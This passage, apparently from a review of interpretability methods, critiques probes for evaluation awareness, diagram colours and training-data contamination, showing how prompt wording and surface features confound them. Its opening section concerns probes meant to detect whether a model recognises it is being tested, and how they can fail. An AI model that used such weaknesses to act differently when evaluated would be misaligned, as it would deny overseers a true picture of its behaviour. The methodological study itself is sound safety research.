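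Collecting more tasks would not solve this problem. Two directions based on the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.37 for different wordings. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine combinations of wording, even on favourable assumptions about how much the models differ.

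The 400 prompts are also confounded, because a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. In one earlier study, directions built with randomly swapped labels reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. Another study found that scores rise with model size across 15 models, and this result was more robust. The correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after the one correction that Noël had the data to make.

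*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test. This should prevent the probe from learning the format of benchmarks, but Noël's results suggest that the choice of wording could still matter a great deal. The four test collections also differ in format. They include both real chats and school mathematics problems, so separating those two would not show that the probe detects test awareness.

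### Colours without the right node

The same shortcut can arise in images. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about diagrams, such as "What color is node A?" Each diagram has five lettered shapes (nodes), some joined by arrows. The model divides the image into small patches, and the probe predicts the answer from the activation of a single patch.

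In pilot experiments, the probes were 100 per cent accurate on some patches. They detected the colour in the patch, whether or not it belonged to node A, which always gave the right answer when node A was in that patch. Other probes relied on the shape in the patch or its position.

The researchers then added an equal number of diagrams without the node or arrow in question, for which the correct answer was "none". A probe that reported only the local colour would be wrong on all of these, so the new probes had to identify the node as well. When the researchers moved node A to the other side of the diagram, the patches with high accuracy moved with it, which is good evidence that the new probes had located the node.

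Yoshida and colleagues also report that probes can read the direction of an arrow from the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B, although the model itself answered only 53.9 per cent of questions about direction correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They counted a probe as successful if it beat chance, but their summary score for each layer is the best score from many patches, and the best of many probes that guess at random will usually beat chance too. The evidence is therefore weaker for arrow directions and paths through several nodes, where the probes were often only slightly above chance, than for colours and shapes.

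### Surface classifiers as a control for contamination probes

A language model's test is contaminated if the model saw the test questions during training. Researchers can look for contamination by training a probe to distinguish the model's activations on texts from its training data from its activations on other texts. If the two sets also differ in topic or style, the probe can separate them without detecting any memory of the texts.

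Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured this danger with a surface classifier, which uses features such as word vectors, letter sequences and text length, but nothing computed by the later layers of the model under study. The classifier was 86 per cent accurate on WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. WikiMIA compares older Wikipedia texts with texts about events after the models' training, so the topics differ. On training and held-out texts from the Pile, a large text collection, the classifier's accuracy was 49 to 52 per cent. A probe's success on the Pile would therefore be much stronger evidence of what the model has learned than success on WikiMIA.

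An earlier probe by Liu and colleagues fits this pattern. Braun reports that its AUROC was 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose training data deliberately included one or two copies of benchmark questions. In those tests, the questions the models had been trained on and the ones they had not came from the same benchmark.

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's, much as selectivity subtracts accuracy on random labels, can produce false positives. In Braun's simulations without any contamination, it did so in between 3 and 99 per cent of cases, depending on how many surface features the classifier had. More features made the classifier less accurate, which made the probe look better by comparison. Braun therefore compares how accuracy changes from layer to layer with the same pattern for two groups of texts that were both absent from training.

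With this method, none of the four comparisons on the Pile showed contamination. Braun also tested models whose training data included a random selection of questions from one benchmark, repeated either 7 or 50 times. Random selection removes any systematic difference between the included and excluded questions, and the surface classifier did no better than chance. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, for the model with only 7 repetitions. It rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the layer-by-layer correction, so the probes did not reliably detect contamination even in models known to be contaminated.
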